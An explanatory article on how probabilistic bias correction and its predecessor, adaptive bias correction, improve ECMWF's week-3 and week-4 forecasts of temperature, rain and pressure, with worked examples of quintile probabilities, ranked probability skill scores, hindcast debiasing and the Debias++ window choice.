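# How probabilistic bias correction learns to fix ECMWF's two-to-six-week weather forecasts

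## Weather forecasts two to six weeks ahead and how they are scored

Probabilistic bias correction (PBC) is a machine-learning method for improving weather forecasts two to six weeks ahead. It adjusts the probabilities an existing forecasting model produces, using the record of how that model's earlier forecasts compared with the weather that followed, and does not simulate the atmosphere itself. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) introduced PBC and tested it chiefly on forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose physics-based model is the usual benchmark at this range. The team included researchers from Microsoft, MIT, Harvard, the University of Toronto and ECMWF. Winn (2026) reported for MIT, in *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out*, that *Nature* published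 the work in October 2026.

Meteorologists call forecasts for two to six weeks ahead "subseasonal". Subseasonal forecasts fall between ordinary forecasts, which reach about two weeks ahead and depend mostly on the current state of the atmosphere, and seasonal outlooks, which depend mostly on slow influences such as ocean temperatures. Neither source of information is strong in between, so the range is nicknamed the "predictability desert" (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026, *AIFS-SUBS*). Farmers, water managers and energy companies still want forecasts for it.

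### Why detail fades after about two weeks

A dynamical, or physics-based, model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and ocean and computes in short time steps how that state should change. The estimate is never exact because instruments leave gaps, and the atmosphere amplifies small errors until they swamp the forecast. This is known as the butterfly effect, after the work of the meteorologist Edward Lorenz.

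The estimate that weather can be predicted about two weeks ahead slightly predates Lorenz's 1969 paper. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early global model doubled every five days and extrapolated from there. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks. Eventually the forecast map differs from the real one about as much as two random maps from the same season differ from each other, and the forecast then holds no information about that particular day.

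Later estimates have moved the limit, but not by much. One estimate that Vonich and Hakim collect puts it at about 15 days in the middle latitudes, even if forecasters could cut today's starting errors to a tenth of their size. Experiments that compare a detailed model with a slightly altered copy of itself give 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts removes some of the random error and extends useful skill to about 23 days.

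Researchers took GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model from Google DeepMind, and repeatedly adjusted the starting state for each of 732 start times in 2020 until the forecast matched what had happened. This reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and some skill lasted beyond 30 days. The procedure can't be used to forecast because it requires knowing the outcome in advance. But it shows that starting states exist from which a model can follow the real weather for a month, which is hard to reconcile with a strict two-week limit.

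It is less clear how much of the gain came from a more accurate starting state. When Vonich and Hakim put the same adjusted states into a different model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%, on day four. Much of the adjustment had apparently compensated for GraphCast's faults. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and made small changes to the model's internal weights instead, which gave about the same improvement. So we cannot tell from a bad day-ten forecast alone whether the starting state or the model was at fault.

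Model faults matter more as the forecast gets longer, because each step takes the output of the previous one as its input. Guan and colleagues regard this compounding as a core difficulty of the subseasonal range, and they consider rain the worst case because it depends on many parts of the model at once and varies so much from place to place. But these errors repeat from one forecast to the next, so forecasters can measure and remove them. For example, if a model cools a region by a tenth of a degree too much each day and nothing checks the drift, every forecast will be two degrees too cold there by day 20. The chaotic growth of starting errors can't be corrected this way, because it pushes the forecast in a different direction each time.

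### What remains predictable

What survives past two weeks is mostly a lean in the odds. The sources are slow or recurring features of the climate system:

- The Madden–Julian Oscillation, a pulse of cloud and rain that travels eastward around the tropics over 30 to 60 days and influences weather far outside them.
- Sudden warmings of the stratosphere above the pole, which can disturb the weather below.
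- Sea-surface temperatures, and the moisture stored in soil.

These only change the odds. A strong Madden–Julian Oscillation today may make a wet week more likely in some region three weeks from now, but it doesn't determine the weather on a given day. These influences also help only in some places and at some times, which Schloer and colleagues describe as "windows of opportunity". They point out that the events behind these windows are rare, so the historical record holds few examples for machine learning models to learn from.

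Judah Cohen, an MIT scientist and coauthor of the PBC work, is more optimistic than those who hold to the traditional two-week limit. He told Winn that the atmosphere could in theory produce endless patterns but "likes to fall into these favorite patterns over and over again", so one event gives some warning of the next. This is a hunch about where skill might come from, and it can be tested by checking whether forecasts score better than chance.

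The predictable signal at this range is weak compared with day-to-day variations in the weather, so forecasters average over a week, which partly cancels the daily ups and downs. They also report how the range of likely outcomes differs from normal. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* says that a map of the average shift "is not a prediction of what will happen". For example, a subseasonal forecast for a cell in central France might give a 30% chance that the week falls among the warmest fifth of past weeks at that time of year, compared with the usual 20%.

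### From an ensemble to five probabilities

A weather model computes one future at a time, so forecasters run it many times to get probabilities. Each run, called a member, starts from a slightly different state, and together the members form an ensemble. Forecasters can be more confident when the members stay close together than when they scatter. According to ECMWF's *Sub-seasonal range forecasts*, the center now runs 101 members every day out to day 46, on a grid of 36 kilometers. One member is an unaltered control, and the other 100 have small changes to the starting state and the model's physics. Until June 2023 the center ran only 51 members, twice a week, so the main test years that Guan and colleagues use for ECMWF's model, 2016 to 2024, include forecasts from both ensemble sizes.

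ERA5 provides a complete record of what actually happened. It is a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a model, and ECMWF provides it hourly from January 1940 to the present on a 31-kilometer grid. Guan and colleagues use the years from 1979 and convert everything to a coarser grid, with cells spanning 1.5 degrees of latitude and longitude. At the equator, each cell is about 167 kilometers on a side, a little smaller than Belgium, so a forecast at this resolution describes a region rather than a town.

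ERA5 is not an entirely neutral standard for scoring forecasts, because its makers used an older version of ECMWF's own forecasting model to produce it, and the model fills in more where observations are sparse. ECMWF also compares forecasts with other rainfall records, but those comparisons do not count toward the rankings in the AI Weather Quest, the forecasting competition whose rules Guan and colleagues adopt throughout.

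Under those rules, the forecast concerns five ranges, or quintiles, each holding a fifth of the past values for that place and time of year. ECMWF's *Forecast Evaluation* defines their boundaries using five weeks from each of the past 20 years: the week starting on the target date and the weeks starting two and four days before and after it. Four thresholds divide the resulting 100 weekly values into five equal groups.

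Suppose that the thresholds for one cell in one week of spring are 8, 10, 12 and 14 °C, and that the ensemble has 100 members, to keep the numbers round. Ten members have a weekly average below 8 °C, 25 are below 10 °C, 45 are below 12 °C and 70 are below 14 °C, so the cumulative probabilities are 0.10, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.70. With 0 and 1 added at the ends, the differences between neighboring values are the probabilities of the five quintiles, from coldest to warmest: 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%. This conversion treats every member as equally likely and uses the model's temperatures without correction.

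Counting members gives a noisy estimate of probability. If the true chance of a quintile is 20%, the share of 101 randomly drawn members that fall in it will typically be off by about four percentage points, which is not small compared with the probability shifts in subseasonal forecasts.

Guan and colleagues forecast three quantities:

- Average temperature two meters above the ground, over land.
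- Total precipitation, over land, leaving out places so dry that even the highest threshold is zero.
- Average air pressure at sea level, over the whole globe.

A cell counts as land if land covers at least half of it. The forecasts cover two periods, days 19–25 (week 3) and days 26–32 (week 4). Weeks 5 and 6 are also subseasonal, but the headline results do not cover them.

### The ranked probability skill score

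A probability forecast is rarely right or wrong outright. If the warmest quintile had a 30% chance and then occurs, the forecast deserves some credit, and it would have deserved more at 50%. The standard measure is the ranked probability score (RPS), which Barnston, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Verification of the First 11 Years of IRI's Seasonal Climate Forecasts*, credit to a 1969 paper by Epstein. With five quintiles it is

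RPS = (F₁ − O₁)² + (F₂ − O₂)² + (F₃ − O₃)² + (F₄ − O₄)²

F₁ to F₄ are the forecast's cumulative probabilities at the four thresholds. Each O is 1 if the observed value fell below the corresponding threshold and 0 otherwise. A fifth term would always be zero, since every value falls below the top of the highest quintile. Lower scores are better, and a forecast that assigns 100% probability to the correct quintile scores 0.

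Scoring cumulative probabilities penalizes near misses less than wide ones. If the warmest quintile occurs, a forecast that favored the second warmest receives a smaller penalty than one that favored the coldest.

On its own an RPS means little, so forecasters compare it with the RPS of climatology, the forecast that gives every quintile its historical 20%. The ranked probability skill score is

RPSS = 1 − RPS of the forecast / RPS of climatology

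A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast that performs as well as climatology scores 0. A negative score means that users would have done better to use the historical frequencies instead of the model.

In the example forecast, F is 0.10, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.70, and climatology's values are 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80. If the week falls in the warmest quintile, every O is 0. The forecast's RPS is then 0.01 + 0.0625 + 0.2025 + 0.49 = 0.765 and climatology's is 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.20, so the RPSS for that week is 0.36. If the week falls in the coldest quintile instead, every O is 1. The forecast's RPS is then 1.765 and climatology's is still 1.20, so the RPSS is −0.47.

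| Quintile that occurs | Forecast chance | RPS of forecast | RPS of climatology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coldest | 10% | 1.765 | 1.20 |
| Second | 15% | 0.965 | 0.60 |
| Middle | 20% | 0.465 | 0.40 |
| Fourth | 25% | 0.365 | 0.60 |
| Warmest | 30% | 0.765 | 1.20 |

The forecast scores worse than climatology in three of the five rows. It scores better over time only because the outcomes in the other two rows are more likely.

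Suppose forecasts like this one are perfectly calibrated, or reliable, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. Weighting the rows by the forecast chances then gives an average RPS of 0.735, compared with 0.80 for climatology. The expected RPSS is therefore (0.80 − 0.735) / 0.80, or about 0.08.

A forecast that gives the warmest fifth of outcomes three times the probability of the coldest fifth, and whose odds are exactly right, earns 0.08 on a scale that runs to 1. After the standard correction, ECMWF's model scores 0.06 to 0.11 for pressure and temperature, so it is about as skillful as that forecast. Barnston and colleagues checked eleven years of seasonal forecasts and also found modest skill when they averaged it over the globe.

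For calibrated forecasts, the expected RPSS grows with the square of the tilt. Doubling the tilt in the example, to 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40%, raises the expected RPSS to about 0.33, four times its earlier value, if the odds are again right. A method that doubles the RPSS has therefore moved the odds about 1.4 times as far from climatology.

Exaggeration gets no such reward. If the true odds are still 10 to 30% and a forecaster issues 0 to 40%, the expected RPS is 0.80 and the RPSS is exactly zero. The forecaster has identified the right direction and thrown away the whole benefit by overstating it. This follows from how the expected score splits up. Writing p for the true cumulative probability at each threshold,

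expected RPS = sum of p(1 − p) + sum of (F − p)²

The first sum is the uncertainty about the weather that adjusting F cannot reduce. The second is the penalty for stating odds that are wrong in direction or degree of confidence. Climatology also incurs this penalty because it never shifts its odds in either direction. A model beats climatology only if its penalty is smaller.

Counting noise slightly lowers the RPSS of even a faultless ensemble. If the M members are random draws from the historical distribution and nothing more is predictable, the expected RPSS is −1/M rather than 0, or about −0.02 for 51 members and −0.01 for 101. That difference of 0.01 matters where scores are around 0.08.

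To score a whole test period, Guan and colleagues add up the RPS over all dates and grid cells, do the same for climatology, and only then divide the forecast total by the climatology total. They weight each cell by the cosine of its latitude because cells shrink toward the poles, so a cell at 60 degrees has half the weight of one at the equator. In the example above, averaging the weekly RPSS values instead would give about 0.04 rather than 0.08, because climatology has a low RPS in weeks near the middle of the range, and dividing by it pulls the average down. ECMWF also rejects simple averaging of weekly scores for period totals in its *Evaluation System*.

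Climatology is an imperfect baseline for temperature because its thresholds come from the past 20 years, and in a warming world recent weeks fall in the warm quintiles more than 20% of the time. A forecast can then beat climatology partly by favoring warm outcomes everywhere, so part of a positive temperature score may reflect the trend rather than anything specific to the week being forecast. Barnston and colleagues saw this in their seasonal forecasts, where temperature scored better than rain partly because of the warming trend.

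### Operational debiasing

So far the example has assumed that the model's temperatures are right on average. Now suppose the model runs two degrees too cold at this lead time, as in the drift described earlier. Every member is two degrees lower, so the members that should have been below 10 °C are now below 8 °C, and so on up the scale. If 90 of the 100 members should have been below 16 °C, the fractions now below the observed thresholds of 8, 10, 12 and 14 °C are 0.25, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.90. A forecast that should have leaned warm now leans cold. The ensemble still contains the signal, but the offset hides it. With the true odds unchanged, the forecast's expected RPS is 0.90 and its RPSS is about −0.13.

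Forecasting centers deal with this by comparing the same members with what the model usually produces. This requires hindcasts (ECMWF calls them re-forecasts), which are forecasts for past dates made with the current model. Archived forecasts are unsuitable because they came from older versions of the model with different errors. ECMWF's *Creation of SUBS-M-Climate* explains that every second day the center runs an 11-member ensemble from the same calendar date in each of the past 20 years. Pooling five neighboring start dates gives 20 × 5 × 11 = 1,100 values for each place and lead time, which form the model's own climate.

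The correction then replaces the observed thresholds with those of the hindcasts. A model that runs two degrees too cold was also two degrees too cold in its hindcasts, so its thresholds are 6, 8, 10 and 12 °C. Ten members fall below 6 °C, 25 below 8 °C, 45 below 10 °C and 70 below 12 °C. The cumulative probabilities return to 0.10, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.70, and the shift cancels without anyone estimating it. Each lead time has its own thresholds, so the method also handles a drift that grows with lead time.

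This is operational debiasing, and Guan and colleagues compare PBC mainly against it. Their version follows ECMWF's protocol but pools nine start dates, which makes 1,980 hindcast values per threshold set. Roberts and Leutbecher (2024), in *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies*, trace the practice of measuring long-range forecasts against a model's own past to studies from 1983 and 1986. They also show that the practice can have side effects when there are few hindcasts. With only five years of hindcasts, the ratio between an ensemble's spread and its typical error, a common check on whether the ensemble is too confident, can change by up to 12% in either direction depending on how the researcher calculates departures from normal.

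Operational debiasing corrects errors in spread as well as constant offsets. If a model's weekly temperatures vary too much over the years, its thresholds are too far apart by the same proportion, so the error cancels. In effect, the method makes the model's overall range of outcomes match the observed range.

But a model can have the right range and still give the wrong probabilities. In an extreme hypothetical case, all of a model's members fall in a single quintile, which changes from forecast to forecast and has no relation to the weather that follows. Over 20 years its hindcasts spread evenly across all five quintiles, so its thresholds are correct and debiasing changes nothing. Its expected RPS is 1.6, twice that of climatology, and its RPSS is −1. Real ensembles are much better, but they can still be overconfident to a lesser degree, and the hindcast thresholds will not reveal it.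 Detecting this error requires comparing the model's past probabilities with what ERA5 recorded afterward.

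## The 2023 method that corrected single values, and the step to probabilities

Before PBC, many of the same researchers developed adaptive bias correction (ABC), a 2023 method for correcting forecasts of single values, such as the average temperature of a coming two-week period. Like PBC, ABC learned from past forecasts and the weather that followed. PBC rebuilds two of ABC's three parts to work on probabilities.

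### From a contest to simple benchmarks

The work began with the Subseasonal Climate Forecast Rodeo, a year-long contest to forecast temperature and rain in the western United States in real time. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages water in 17 western states, launched it with the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Judah Cohen worried that forecasters were not making the best use of historical data, according to his coauthor Lester Mackey's slides, *Improving Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*. Their team placed first for temperature in weeks 3 and 4 and second for rain in weeks 5 and 6, as Microsoft's *Predicting the 'holy grail' of climate forecasting* reports.

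*Improving Subseasonal Forecasting in the Western U.S. with Machine Learning* (Hwang, Orenstein and colleagues, 2018) presented a system that combined two regression models. One started with a wide range of weather measurements and model forecasts and dropped those that did not help. The other used only past values of the quantity it was forecasting. According to Microsoft's *Subseasonal Climate Forecasting*, averaging both with the debiased forecasts of CFSv2, the main US physics-based model at this range, raised CFSv2's skill over 2011–2018 by 40–50% for temperature and 129–169% for rain.

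In 2021 the group turned to much simpler methods. In *Learned Benchmarks for Subseasonal Forecasting*, Mouatadid, Orenstein and colleagues took three approaches forecasters already used and tuned the details using past data. Climatology++ was a tunable historical average, CFSv2++ was a learned correction of CFSv2, and Persistence++ blended CFSv2 with recent weather. Across the contiguous US, the three outperformed both ECMWF's ensemble and more elaborate machine-learning methods.

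Climatology++ does not use a weather model, yet its rain forecasts were 9% more accurate than CFSv2's and 250% more skillful. The percentage gain in skill is so much larger because CFSv2 had very little skill to begin with.

### What the three parts of ABC learn

Mouatadid, Orenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive bias correction for improved subseasonal forecasting*, extended the CFSv2 correction to any physics-based model and renamed it Dynamical++. ABC is the equal-weight average of the three methods. They train only on past temperature, rain and forecasts:

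- Climatology++ outputs the mean or median of past observations around the same calendar date. Past errors determine how many days on each side of the date it includes, from 0 to 10, and for temperature also how many years.
- Dynamical++ starts from the model's forecast, subtracts the model's average forecast for similar dates and adds the average observation for those dates. If the model has run 1.5 °C too cold in early March, its next early-March forecast goes up by 1.5 °C. The window extends up to 35 days on each side, and the method can also average forecasts issued on as many as 42 different dates.
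- Persistence++ fits a separate linear regression for each grid cell. Its inputs are the model's forecast, the historical average and two earlier observations of the same quantity.

The method is "adaptive" because the settings of Climatology++ and Dynamical++ can change with every forecast, with each using whichever settings gave the smallest error over the preceding three years. A wide window supplies more past cases but mixes in weather from other parts of the season, and the best width differs between models and times of year. For each test forecast, the researchers trained and tuned ABC only on data available when that forecast would have been issued.

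### The US tests

Mouatadid and colleagues tested ABC on 376 grid cells covering the contiguous US, using forecasts for 2018–2021. The forecasts concerned two-week averages of temperature and two-week totals of rain, for weeks 3–4 and weeks 5–6. ABC improved all eight physics-based models they tried. The results for ECMWF and CFSv2, compared with the uncorrected models, were:

| Model | Quantity | Skill before correction | Gain with ABC |
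|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | Temperature | 0.18–0.25 | 60–90% |
| ECMWF | Rain | 0.11–0.15 | 40–69% |
| CFSv2 | Temperature | 0.08–0.17 | 109–289% |
| CFSv2 | Rain | 0.05–0.07 | 165–253% |

ABC also did better than operational debiasing, which in this study simply shifted forecasts by the average hindcast error. It beat two other statistical corrections and a small neural network.

Once ABC had corrected them, even weak models forecast rain almost as well as the best physics-based model. Mouatadid and colleagues conclude that systematic errors explain much of the difference in skill between models. That may be right, but the corrected forecasts would have moved closer together anyway, because Climatology++ supplies a third of every ABC forecast and is identical whichever model is being corrected. Persistence++ also draws on the same past observations for every model.

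ABC reduced CFSv2's average rainfall error much more than ECMWF's. CFSv2 forecast 8.3 mm too much rain on average before correction and about half a millimeter too little after it. ECMWF's forecasts were 8.1 mm too dry before correction and still 6.2 mm too dry after it. Mouatadid and colleagues suggest that recent shifts in regional climate may explain the remaining error, since a correction learned from past years lags behind such shifts.

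Other researchers have since applied the method to another part of the world, in *Adaptive bias correction for subseasonal temperature forecasting in East Asia* (Wu and Ji, 2026).

### Why these scores cannot be compared with RPSS

The skill measure in the US tests was the uncentered anomaly correlation, which the Rodeo also used. For each date it compares two maps: the forecast's departures from normal and the observed departures. Writing f for the forecast, y for the observation and c for the 1981–2010 average for that date in each cell,

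skill = sum of (f − c)(y − c) / √[sum of (f − c)² × sum of (y − c)²]

The sums run over all cells. If a forecast has departures of +1, +2 and −1 °C in three cells and the observed departures are +2, +1 and +1 °C, the skill is (2 + 2 − 1) / √(6 × 6) = 0.5. Skill can range from −1 to 1.

Doubling every departure from normal in the forecast leaves this score unchanged because the factor of two cancels, whereas RPSS heavily penalizes exaggeration. Unlike RPSS, the correlation also can't score a climatology forecast, one of exactly normal conditions everywhere, because its formula gives 0/0.

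The scores are also on different scales. A forecast with a correlation of r can reduce squared error by at most a fraction r² relative to always forecasting the average, so a correlation of 0.25 corresponds to a reduction of at most about 6%, and 0.15 to at most about 2%. RPSS measures the reduction in squared error directly, although the errors are in probabilities rather than degrees or millimeters. An RPSS of 0.08 is therefore not necessarily worse than a correlation of 0.25. The ABC tests also used two-week periods over one country, whereas the PBC tests use single weeks over the globe.

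A forecast can also score above zero on this correlation without any information about the coming weeks. The reference average c comes from only 30 years, so it differs from the true long-term average by some random amount. If years are independent and equally variable, a forecaster who knew only the true average would have an expected skill of about 1/√31, or 0.18, because the error in c contributes to both the forecast's and the observation's difference from c. That is more than ECMWF's uncorrected model scored for rain. Climatology++ can estimate the true average from more years and a wider window than c uses, so some of ABC's gain for rain may come from a better estimate of normal rainfall rather than new information about the weeks ahead.

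### Finding the conditions in which ABC helps

A correction that improves forecasts on average can still make them worse on some dates. Mouatadid and colleagues looked for those dates with Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a team's payoff among its members. A member's share is the average difference it makes to the payoff when it joins each possible group of the others.

In the main example, the payoff was the amount by which ABC outscored debiased ECMWF on a given date, for rain in weeks 3–4. The "members" were 13 facts known when the forecast went out, including the month, sea-surface temperatures, sea ice and the phase of the Madden–Julian Oscillation. The calculation compares groups of similar dates. For example, if ABC's advantage averaged 0.06 over all dates and 0.10 over dates in the same phase of the oscillation, the phase's contribution in that comparison would be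 0.04. The phase's Shapley value is the average of such contributions, calculated with different sets of the other facts already held fixed. The method requires no retraining or extra forecasts.

The most important factors were two large-scale pressure patterns in the middle of the atmosphere, followed by the Madden–Julian Oscillation. One of the pressure patterns most often helped ABC when it resembled the positive phase of the Arctic Oscillation, in which pressure over the Arctic and pressure over the middle latitudes vary in opposite directions. The Madden–Julian Oscillation helped most often in phases 2, 4, 5 and 8 and least often in phase 1. This result is harder to interpret because the phases form a cycle, which puts phase 1 between phases 8 and 2, and some of the pattern may be noise.

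Mouatadid and colleagues then built a forecast that uses ABC when at least two of the 13 factors are in a favorable state and debiased ECMWF otherwise. In the preprint, Mouatadid, Orenstein and colleagues (2022), *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting*, at least two factors were favorable on 81% of dates. On those dates, ABC's average score was 0.22 and debiased ECMWF's was 0.13. Over all dates, the averages were 0.21 and 0.15, which implies that debiased ECMWF did better on the remaining dates, averaging about 0.24 to ABC's 0.15. Switching between the two would therefore raise the overall average from ABC's 0.21 to about 0.23.

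This gain is probably too optimistic, because the researchers identified the favorable states and chose the threshold of two on the same dates they used for scoring. The most striking result, a skill of 0.45 when seven or more factors were favorable, comes from 2% of the forecasts. Part of ABC's advantage also came from debiased ECMWF's low skill. As the required number of favorable factors rose from zero to four, ABC's skill rose from 0.21 to 0.25, while debiased ECMWF's fell from 0.15 to 0.08.

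### From one value to a distribution

ABC produces one value per place and period. A water manager who wants to know the chance of a very wet fortnight needs a distribution. Mouatadid and colleagues wrote that the ideal method would optimize a probabilistic score directly, but they offered a substitute that needs less computation. It shifts every ensemble member by the amount the correction changes the ensemble's average. One copy of ECMWF's 51-member ensemble gets the Dynamical++ shift, another gets the Persistence++ shift, and the single Climatology++ value brings the total to 103 values. The combined ensemble's probabilities scored better than ECMWF's own for both quantities, at every forecast range and in every season.

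But a shift moves the center of a forecast without changing the distances between members. For example, a +1 °C correction moves members that lie between 11 and 13 °C to between 12 and 14 °C, even if the record shows that the model is often off by three degrees when its members agree this closely. Combining two copies widens the range somewhat when Dynamical++ and Persistence++ disagree, but the size of their disagreement need not match the real uncertainty.

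For rain, correcting the average can also distort the shape of the forecast distribution. If a third of the members are completely dry and the correction adds 2 mm to each, all the members in that copy become wet, and the forecast chance of a dry fortnight falls from a third to zero.

Correcting the cumulative probabilities avoids both problems, because each threshold can have its own correction. For example, a model's members might bunch too closely around normal, so that its average cumulative probabilities over many years are 0.05, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.95, while the observed frequencies are 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80. Raising the first two and lowering the last two makes both extremes more likely and leaves the center in place. No shift in degrees can do this, because moving members toward the cold end takes them away from the warm end.

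Guan and colleagues built PBC on this principle. The method first converts an ensemble into cumulative probabilities at the quintile thresholds, which come from either observations or the model's own hindcasts. Debias++ and Persistence++ then correct these probabilities in parallel. Debias++ subtracts the average error on similar dates, while Persistence++ uses a regression on the forecast, the climate record and recent weather. Because both treat each threshold separately, they can produce impossible results, such as a higher chance of staying below 10 °C than below 12 °C. PBC replaces any such set of probabilities with the closest set that never decreases as the threshold rises. It then averages the two resulting forecasts with equal weight.

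## Debias++: subtracting the average error on similar dates

If a model has given an event an average chance of 28% at this time of year, but the event has happened only 19% of the time, its next forecast is probably about nine percentage points too high, so Debias++ subtracts nine points. It calculates a separate correction for each grid cell, quintile threshold and target date.

### The calculation for one threshold

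Take one grid cell, the lowest of its four temperature thresholds, and an ECMWF forecast from Thursday, March 5, 2020. Counting that day as day 1, week 3 (days 19–25) runs from March 23 to March 29. Suppose that 35% of the ensemble members fall below the threshold. The algorithm that Guan and colleagues describe then works as follows:

1. Collect the weeks from the past 20 years that started close to March 23 in the calendar. With a window of 14 days on each side, these are the weeks that started between March 9 and April 6.
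2. Average the probabilities the model gave for those weeks at the same lead time. In this example the average is 0.28.
3. Average the outcomes. A past week counts as 1 if its temperature was below the threshold and as 0 otherwise, so the average is the observed frequency, here 0.19.
4. Subtract the difference, 0.28 − 0.19 = 0.09, from today's forecast. The 0.35 becomes 0.26.
5. If the result is below 0 or above 1, replace it with 0 or 1.

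As a formula,

corrected F = today's F − (average past F − average past O), limited to the range 0 to 1

The algorithm measures calendar distance around the year, so December 28 is close to January 5.

The past forecasts are partly 11-member hindcasts and partly the larger ensembles that ECMWF issued in real time from May 2015 onward. Mixing them does little harm because the share of members below a threshold, though noisier in a small ensemble, is the same on average. An average error learned from 11-member ensembles therefore also applies to a 101-member ensemble.

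Debias++ always counts members against the observed thresholds rather than the model's own, so it corrects the raw forecast and replaces operational debiasing. Each past week has its own thresholds, which come from the 20 years before it.

To imitate real use, the calculation leaves out any week that was unfinished when the forecast was issued. On March 5, the latest complete week was the one that began on February 27, 25 days before March 23. A 14-day window therefore contains only weeks from earlier years, though wider windows can include a few from the current year.

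Step 5 matters when the raw forecast is close to 0 or 1. A raw chance of 5% minus nine points would be −4%, which the algorithm raises to zero. This improves the RPS whatever the weather, because 0 is closer than −0.04 to both possible outcomes. But if the week does fall below the threshold, a 0% forecast still receives a penalty of 1 at that threshold, compared with 0.64 for climatology.

### The observed frequency as the starting point

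Leaving out the limits, the same formula can also be written as

corrected F = average past O + (today's F − average past F)

In the example, this is 0.19 + (0.35 − 0.28) = 0.26. Debias++ starts with how often the event has happened and adds the difference between today's forecast and the model's usual one.

Because of the warming trend, the observed frequency for temperature need not be the 20% that the definition of a quintile suggests. Suppose a region has warmed enough for the observed frequencies at the four thresholds to be 0.15, 0.33, 0.52 and 0.74, instead of 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80. If those frequencies persist, a forecaster who issued them every week would have an RPSS of about 0.02 without knowing anything about the weeks ahead, a quarter of the 0.08 in the earlier example of a good subseasonal forecast. Debias++ can gain this part of the score even where the model's forecasts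 don't reflect the trend.

For rain, the gap can be much larger. In a cell where more than a fifth of weeks are dry, the lowest threshold is zero. Weekly totals can't be negative, so the event "below the lowest threshold" never happens under the scoring rule, but climatology still assigns it a probability of 20%. Raw ensemble members can't fall below zero either, so the raw probability and its average error are both 0, and Debias++ leaves the forecast at 0. If the model produces a little drizzle in weeks that should be dry, its own lowest threshold is above zero, and operational debiasing gives the impossible event a probability of about 20%.

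### Changing the spread and shape

Repeating the calculation at the other three thresholds can change the whole distribution. In this continuation of the example, the model has put too many weeks in both the coldest and the warmest quintile:

| Threshold | Average past forecast | Observed frequency | Correction | Today's forecast | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.28 | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
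| Second | 0.45 | 0.39 | −0.06 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Third | 0.57 | 0.60 | +0.03 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Highest | 0.70 | 0.79 | +0.09 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

The model has given an average chance of 70% that a week will fall below the highest threshold, but 79% of weeks did. Debias++ therefore adds nine percentage points at that threshold, while it subtracts nine at the lowest. Today's raw chances for the five quintiles, from coldest to warmest, are 35, 17, 12, 13 and 23%. After correction they are 26, 20, 21, 19 and 14%.

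The correction narrows the forecast, lowering the two outer quintiles from 58% to 40% of the total. It also removes the dip in the middle of the raw forecast.

The corrected forecast still leans toward cold. Today's raw forecast gave the coldest quintile seven percentage points more than the model usually does and the warmest quintile seven points less. The corrected forecast differs from the observed frequencies by the same amounts. It gives the coldest quintile 26%, compared with an observed 19%, and the warmest 14%, compared with an observed 21%.

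### How wide the window should be

A window of 14 days on each side spans 29 days, but the week that starts on the last day runs six days longer, so the window covers 35 days of weather. That makes five separate weeks a year, or 100 over 20 years. Windows of 28 and 35 days on each side contain 180 and 220 separate weeks over the same 20 years. Using overlapping weeks adds more cases, but they mostly repeat the same weather.

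With 100 independent weeks, the observed frequency is about as noisy as a count of 100 ensemble members, so it will typically be off by four percentage points. Most of that error carries over into the correction. A nine-point correction from a 14-day window is therefore probably at least partly real, but a two-point correction could easily be noise.

The noise in the correction also lowers the expected RPSS. If the weeks are independent and the model's forecasts vary little, the loss is about 1/n, where n is the number of weeks. This is 0.01 for the narrowest window and a little under 0.005 for the widest. Scores at this range are so low that even a gain of 0.005 is useful.

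Including weeks from other parts of the season does less damage than one might expect. If the error grows steadily from February to April, the weeks before and after the target date balance out, and the average is still right for March. The trouble comes when the error peaks or dips near the target date. For example, a model might handle melting snow badly, so that its error at one threshold is nine points at the height of the melt and only three points five weeks earlier or later. If the error follows a smooth curve between these values, the three windows compare as follows:

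| Window on each side | Separate weeks in 20 years | Typical error from noise | Error from smoothing the peak | Combined typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 100 | 4.0 points | 0.3 points | 4.0 points |
| 28 days | 180 | 3.0 points | 1.3 points | 3.2 points |
| 35 days | 220 | 2.7 points | 2.0 points | 3.4 points |

The middle window is slightly better than the others in this case. A sharper peak would favor the narrow window, and a flatter peak would favor the widest. Weather also persists from one week to the next, so the weeks are not fully independent. This makes the real noise larger, which favors wider windows.

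For each target date, Debias++ uses whichever of the three windows gave the lowest average RPS over the preceding three years. According to its instructions on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, the 2023 method's software makes this kind of selection for Climatology++ by first generating forecasts with every setting and then using a tuner to select one.

The choice of window can differ between temperature, rain and pressure, between week 3 and week 4, and from one target date to the next. But the four thresholds must share a window, because the RPS sums over all of them. The algorithm also uses a single window for the entire map, so a place with a short, sharp snowmelt gets the same window as a tropical coast where the model's error hardly changes all year. The advantage is that the comparison uses three years of forecasts for thousands of cells and has only three candidates, so there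 is little risk of picking a window by luck.

In their 2023 method, Dynamical++, Mouatadid and colleagues searched much more widely. They also allowed a window of zero days, which includes only the same calendar date in earlier years. With 20 years of data, that would leave 20 weeks and a typical noise of nine points, as large as the whole correction in the example. Dynamical++ went back only 12 years, although it corrected average temperatures and rainfall rather than frequencies.

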